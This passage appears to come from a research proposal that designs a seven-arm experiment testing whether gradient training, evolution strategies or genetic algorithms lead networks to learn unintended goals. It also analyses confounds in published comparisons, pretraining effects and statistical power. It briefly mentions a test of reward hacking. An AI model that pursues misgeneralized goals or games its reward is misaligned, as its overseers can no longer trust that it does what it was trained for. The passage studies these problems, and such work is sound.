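Arm 2 adds the random drift of an ES to gradient training. After each step, the program adds noise with a standard deviation of α/√N to every weight, where α and N are the learning rate and population size of the ES in arm 3. With α = 0.00075 and N = 30, the standard deviation is about 0.00014. If arms 1 and 2 produce different goals, drift alone can change a network's goals.

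Arm 3 replaces the calculated gradient with a comparison of scores. When σ is small, the average step of an ES follows the ordinary gradient, so arms 2 and 3 should behave almost identically if their steps are the same length. A clear difference between them would mean either that the setup has a flaw or that comparing scores has an effect the theory doesn't predict.

Arm 4 should change only σ. Published experiments usually change the learning rate, α, too. Qiu and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues both kept α at half of σ, so a larger σ also meant a longer random walk. The expected squared length of that walk, α²dT/N, depends on α but not on σ, so keeping α fixed would separate the effect of σ from the effect of a longer walk.

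A very small σ causes two practical problems in language models. First, most copies give the same answers and get the same score. Cho and Han note that ES fine-tuning has worked with a population size of 1 when the reward reflected the probability of the correct text, but has often needed about 30 when answers counted only as right or wrong. A finer reward would help, though every arm of the experiment would have to use it. Second, many models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so changes much smaller than that are mostly lost to rounding.

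EGGROLL would reduce the compute needed for large populations, but it could distort arm 4. Kaya and Hashemi proved that its simplified noise changes the average direction of the update as well as its randomness. In a small example they constructed, one point is a peak of both the reward and the smoothed reward, yet EGGROLL moves away from it at rank 1 and toward it at rank 2. For small noise, the main distortion is proportional to σ²/r, where r is the rank, and it disappears if the reward is quadratic. EGGROLL is therefore a safer substitute for an ordinary ES in arm 3 than in arm 4.

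### Lineages, genomes and culture

In arm 5, the program keeps the best networks as parents, and each child takes some neurons from one parent and the rest from another. This adds lineages and recombination. If the result differs from arm 4's, a version with mutation alone would show whether lineages or recombination caused the difference.

Recombination works badly when two parents do the same job with different neurons, because a child may inherit one part twice and another not at all. Starting every lineage from the same network should reduce this problem. Mutation size could also confound the comparison, because a genetic algorithm may need much smaller mutations than an ES, as it did in the experiment with walking robots. An extra ES run with equally small noise would show whether mutation size alone explains a difference.

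Arm 6 makes the largest change because it adds two levels, genome and brain. An outer search evolves short codes that set each network's starting weights and rewards. The networks then learn by gradient descent. The search selects codes by how often the trained networks reach doors, and passes only the codes to the next generation.

Three intermediate versions would break this change into parts. In the first, a code builds the network, which then doesn't learn. In the second, evolution sets the network's starting weights directly, and the network then learns from the door reward. In the third, a code builds the network, which then learns from the door reward. If networks acquire stray goals only when the code also sets their rewards, that would support Pope's explanation of why people don't pursue genetic fitness.

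In arm 7, new networks can watch the previous generation's best network while they learn, with the same total experience as in arm 6. This arm mainly concerns the argument from speed, which mazes alone can't test, so the experimenters would also need to check whether many untrained skills improve together by more than expected from the reward.

The series leaves out three other differences that critics cite, but experimenters could vary them within any arm:

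- To imitate selection with a shifting target, they could change which object earns the reward partway through training.
- To imitate developers who notice a problem, they could add a few mazes with blue doors.
- To test whether it matters that a network already has the right concept, they could start with one that has learned to recognize doors.

### Confounds in published comparisons

Researchers have already compared gradient training with an ES on language models, but the training runs they compared differ in more than the optimizer. The table lists the main confounds in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, Hoy and colleagues, and Abdi and colleagues, though not every confound affects all three.

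| Confound | ES | GRPO | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | Always the most probable | Random, by probability | Random in both |
| KL penalty | None | Present in some experiments | None in either |
| Size of the update | Very large | Small | Random drift of equal size in the GRPO model |
| Training length | 100 to 1,000 steps | Often a different measure, such as passes through the data | Models saved throughout training and compared at equal reward |
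| Learning rate | Constant | Sometimes falls during training | The same schedule for both |
| Tuning | Often one setting for all models | Sometimes the best of several for each model | Equal numbers of settings |

Training data can differ too. In the mathematics comparison by Qiu and colleagues, one of the three published gradient-based models was trained on its developers' own collection of problems, while the ES models were trained on a standard set.

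Training length can change how much more forgetting an ES appears to cause than GRPO. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn with an ES, the model lost much of its skill at the earlier tasks with 300 steps per task, but was far more stable with 100. The longer runs alone would suggest that an ES causes much more forgetting than GRPO, while the shorter runs suggest a modest difference.

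Two models can also earn the same reward for different reasons. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola found that when random changes to a 3-billion-weight model raised its score on school mathematics, 19.0 percentage points came from putting answers in the required format and only 12.3 from solving more problems. A large part of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting. If an experiment matched two models on such a score, one might have learned more arithmetic and the other more formatting. Teaching the format before the comparison would largely prevent this.

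### Matching reward, behavior and drift

Matching reward is fairly easy. The experimenters can save checkpoints of each model throughout training and pair those that score equally on new problems similar to the training problems.

Matching KL divergence is harder because the two methods change behavior in different places. The table shows how far Hoy and colleagues' models had moved from the original model after training on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, averaged over three runs.

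| Measured on | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Chemistry | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Reading questions | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The GRPO model had changed more on the training task, and the ES model had changed more on chemistry and reading. Training the ES model longer would narrow the gap on the training task but probably widen it on chemistry and reading. An experimenter therefore has to choose in advance which prompts to match the models on, and ordinary prompts unrelated to the goals are the best choice. Matching them on the goal tests would hide the effect the experiment is meant to find, because a model that has switched goals will behave differently on those tests.

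The weights are harder still to match from the ES side. To shrink the random walk after Countdown to GRPO's distance of 1 by scoring more copies, Hoy and colleagues would have needed

N = α²dT = 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 = 225,000

copies per step instead of 30. Adding random drift to the GRPO model costs almost nothing.

Suppose 70% of ES models and 50% of GRPO models pursue the wrong goal. If the rate among GRPO models rises to 70% after the experimenters add random drift, the drift is enough to explain the difference. If it stays at 50%, smoothing becomes a more likely cause. The experimenters should add the drift both during training and all at once afterward, because gradient training can repair some of the damage only while it is still running.

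### Goals inherited from pretraining

Even with all these controls, both copies start from weights that gradient descent produced. They may inherit their goals and concepts from pretraining, so the choice of fine-tuning optimizer may have little effect on those goals and concepts.

*Neural Thickets* provides the strongest evidence for this concern. Gan and Isola measured how often a random change to a pretrained model improves it at a task. For a model with weights θ and score s, they defined the density of good solutions as

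δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where ε is random noise and m is the size of the improvement. With a noise scale of 0.001, the density rose steadily with size in models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Most of the improved copies were specialists that did better on one task and worse on others.

The density is high enough that a program can skip training steps and let the best random copies vote, as in the Countdown experiment with 5,000 copies. A version with 2,000 copies reached 70% accuracy in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors. Voting over 50 answers also brought models trained with PPO, GRPO and an ES to about 79% each. Gan and Isola conclude that the choice of method matters little once a model has a good enough starting point.

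The same procedure gets almost nothing right on a model without pretraining, whatever its size. It also failed on a pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights. So even if the optimizer makes no difference in fine-tuning, it might make a difference in training from scratch.

A much smaller experiment shows how pretraining determines whether random changes can improve a network. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves, then searched for random changes that helped it continue a straight line. Without pretraining, small changes barely affected its output. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different continuations, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so random changes did not improve it.

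In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) fine-tuned 18 language models by adding one list of numbers to each layer's internal signals. The list was the same for every input, so it couldn't encode how to treat one question differently from another. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA adapters, which contain far more numbers. The original models must therefore have contained most of what they needed to answer these questions.

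Fine-tuning may still add something. Gröger and colleagues split LoRA's changes into a part shared by all inputs and a part that varied between inputs. The shared part alone kept 85% of the task improvement, but the varying part alone kept 61%, so the shared part wasn't always necessary. The shared part did least well on arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have taught, such as a letter cipher.

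Gröger and colleagues also found a limit to random guessing. Some behaviors appeared only within a narrow range of internal changes, and for the three narrowest of the nine tested, random changes to the weights produced no improved copy in any of the 18 models. An ES might still reach such behaviors because it takes many steps, but this result suggests that pretraining doesn't make every goal equally easy to find. They trained their adapters with gradient methods and measured skills and styles of answering, so their results are only indirect evidence about goals.

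These results suggest that a fine-tuning experiment would be more informative if it used goals that pretraining is unlikely to have favored. For example, the two goals could be collecting objects with one invented property and collecting objects with another, where the two properties always occur together in training. The experimenters should first check that the original model doesn't already prefer one of the properties.

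The other is to start from different stages of pretraining. Gröger and colleagues used public versions of the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-2 saved during pretraining. The model could classify text by 9 billion tokens of training, but it needed more than ten times as many to answer science questions. Researchers could fine-tune several of these versions with both optimizers. If the gap between the optimizers shrinks as pretraining continues, goals inherited from pretraining are probably hiding an effect of the optimizer.

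### Training from scratch

The most direct solution is to skip pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues have shown that evolution can train a language model from random weights, though only a very small one. It had 6 layers with a width of 256 and predicted text one character at a time. They trained it with EGGROLL on only 16 sequences of text per step.

With the largest population, about a million copies, the evolved model averaged 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent on equally small batches, averaged 3.58. Training the evolved model took about 180 times as many processor-hours.

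This shows that pretraining by evolution is possible, but it is weak evidence about the optimizer itself, because the two models differed in more than how they learned. The evolved model was a recurrent network that stored its weights as whole numbers, a design chosen to suit EGGROLL. Both models were also very weak, since large language models need less than 1 bit per byte on similar text. A model that needs 3.40 has probably learned little beyond which characters tend to follow which, so it would have no goals to test.

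Small networks that play games are a more practical choice. Sarkar and colleagues also trained three-layer networks from scratch in 16 environments, including puzzles and simulated robots, with 10 runs in each. EGGROLL matched an ordinary ES in seven environments, beat it in seven and did worse in two. They measured only reward, but researchers could use networks of this size for all seven arms. Researchers could also run the first four arms on language models to test whether any effect persists in pretrained models.

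### How many runs the experiment needs

Because goals vary from seed to seed, each run counts as one observation, however many test mazes the network sees. To tell a misgeneralization rate of p₁ from one of p₂, each arm needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50% and 70%, this is

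(1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.04 ≈ 93

runs per arm, or 651 for all seven. Telling 50% from 60% would take about 390 per arm.

Current ES experiments are far smaller. Hoy and colleagues used three runs per method for their main comparisons, and Qiu and colleagues used four per setting in their test of reward hacking. With three runs per group, the difference would not be statistically significant even if every network in one group went wrong and none in the other did. With four, only a split that complete would be significant. If the true rates were 50% and 70%, such a split would occur less than 2% of the time.

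Seven arms give six neighboring pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level gives roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm. Kaya and Hashemi faced the same problem when they compared two versions of EGGROLL in 14 settings. Eleven improvements were significant when tested individually, but only nine remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction here would be to divide the 5% by six, which would raise the requirement to 144 runs per arm, or about 1,000 in total.

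Running only arms 1 and 4 at first would take less compute. If they differ, the experimenters can run the arms between them to find out why. But this could miss features with opposite effects. If drift raised the misgeneralization rate by 20 points and smoothing lowered it by 20, arms 1 and 4 would look the same.

### What a null result would mean

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have found a real one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the optimizer affects the goals networks learn. The test misses a real effect with probability m, and when there is no effect it correctly finds none 95% of the time. After a null result, the probability of a real effect is

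0.5m / (0.5m + 0.5 × 0.95) = m / (m + 0.95)

The table shows this for two sizes of experiment, assuming that a real effect would mean rates of 50% and 70%.

| Runs per arm | Chance of missing a real effect | Probability of an effect after a null result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 60% | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 93 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.94 |

A small experiment can therefore provide good evidence that the optimizer matters, but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

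A null result is even weaker evidence if models inherit their goals from pretraining. Suppose pretraining determines the goal in three quarters of fine-tuning runs, and half of those runs go wrong under either optimizer. In the remaining quarter, the rates are 50% and 70%, as before. The overall rates are then 50% and 55%, and an experiment with 93 runs per arm would miss the difference about 90% of the time. A null result would lower the probability of an effect only from 0.50 to 0.49. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take nearly 1,600 runs per arm, so it is better to start with small networks trained from scratch.
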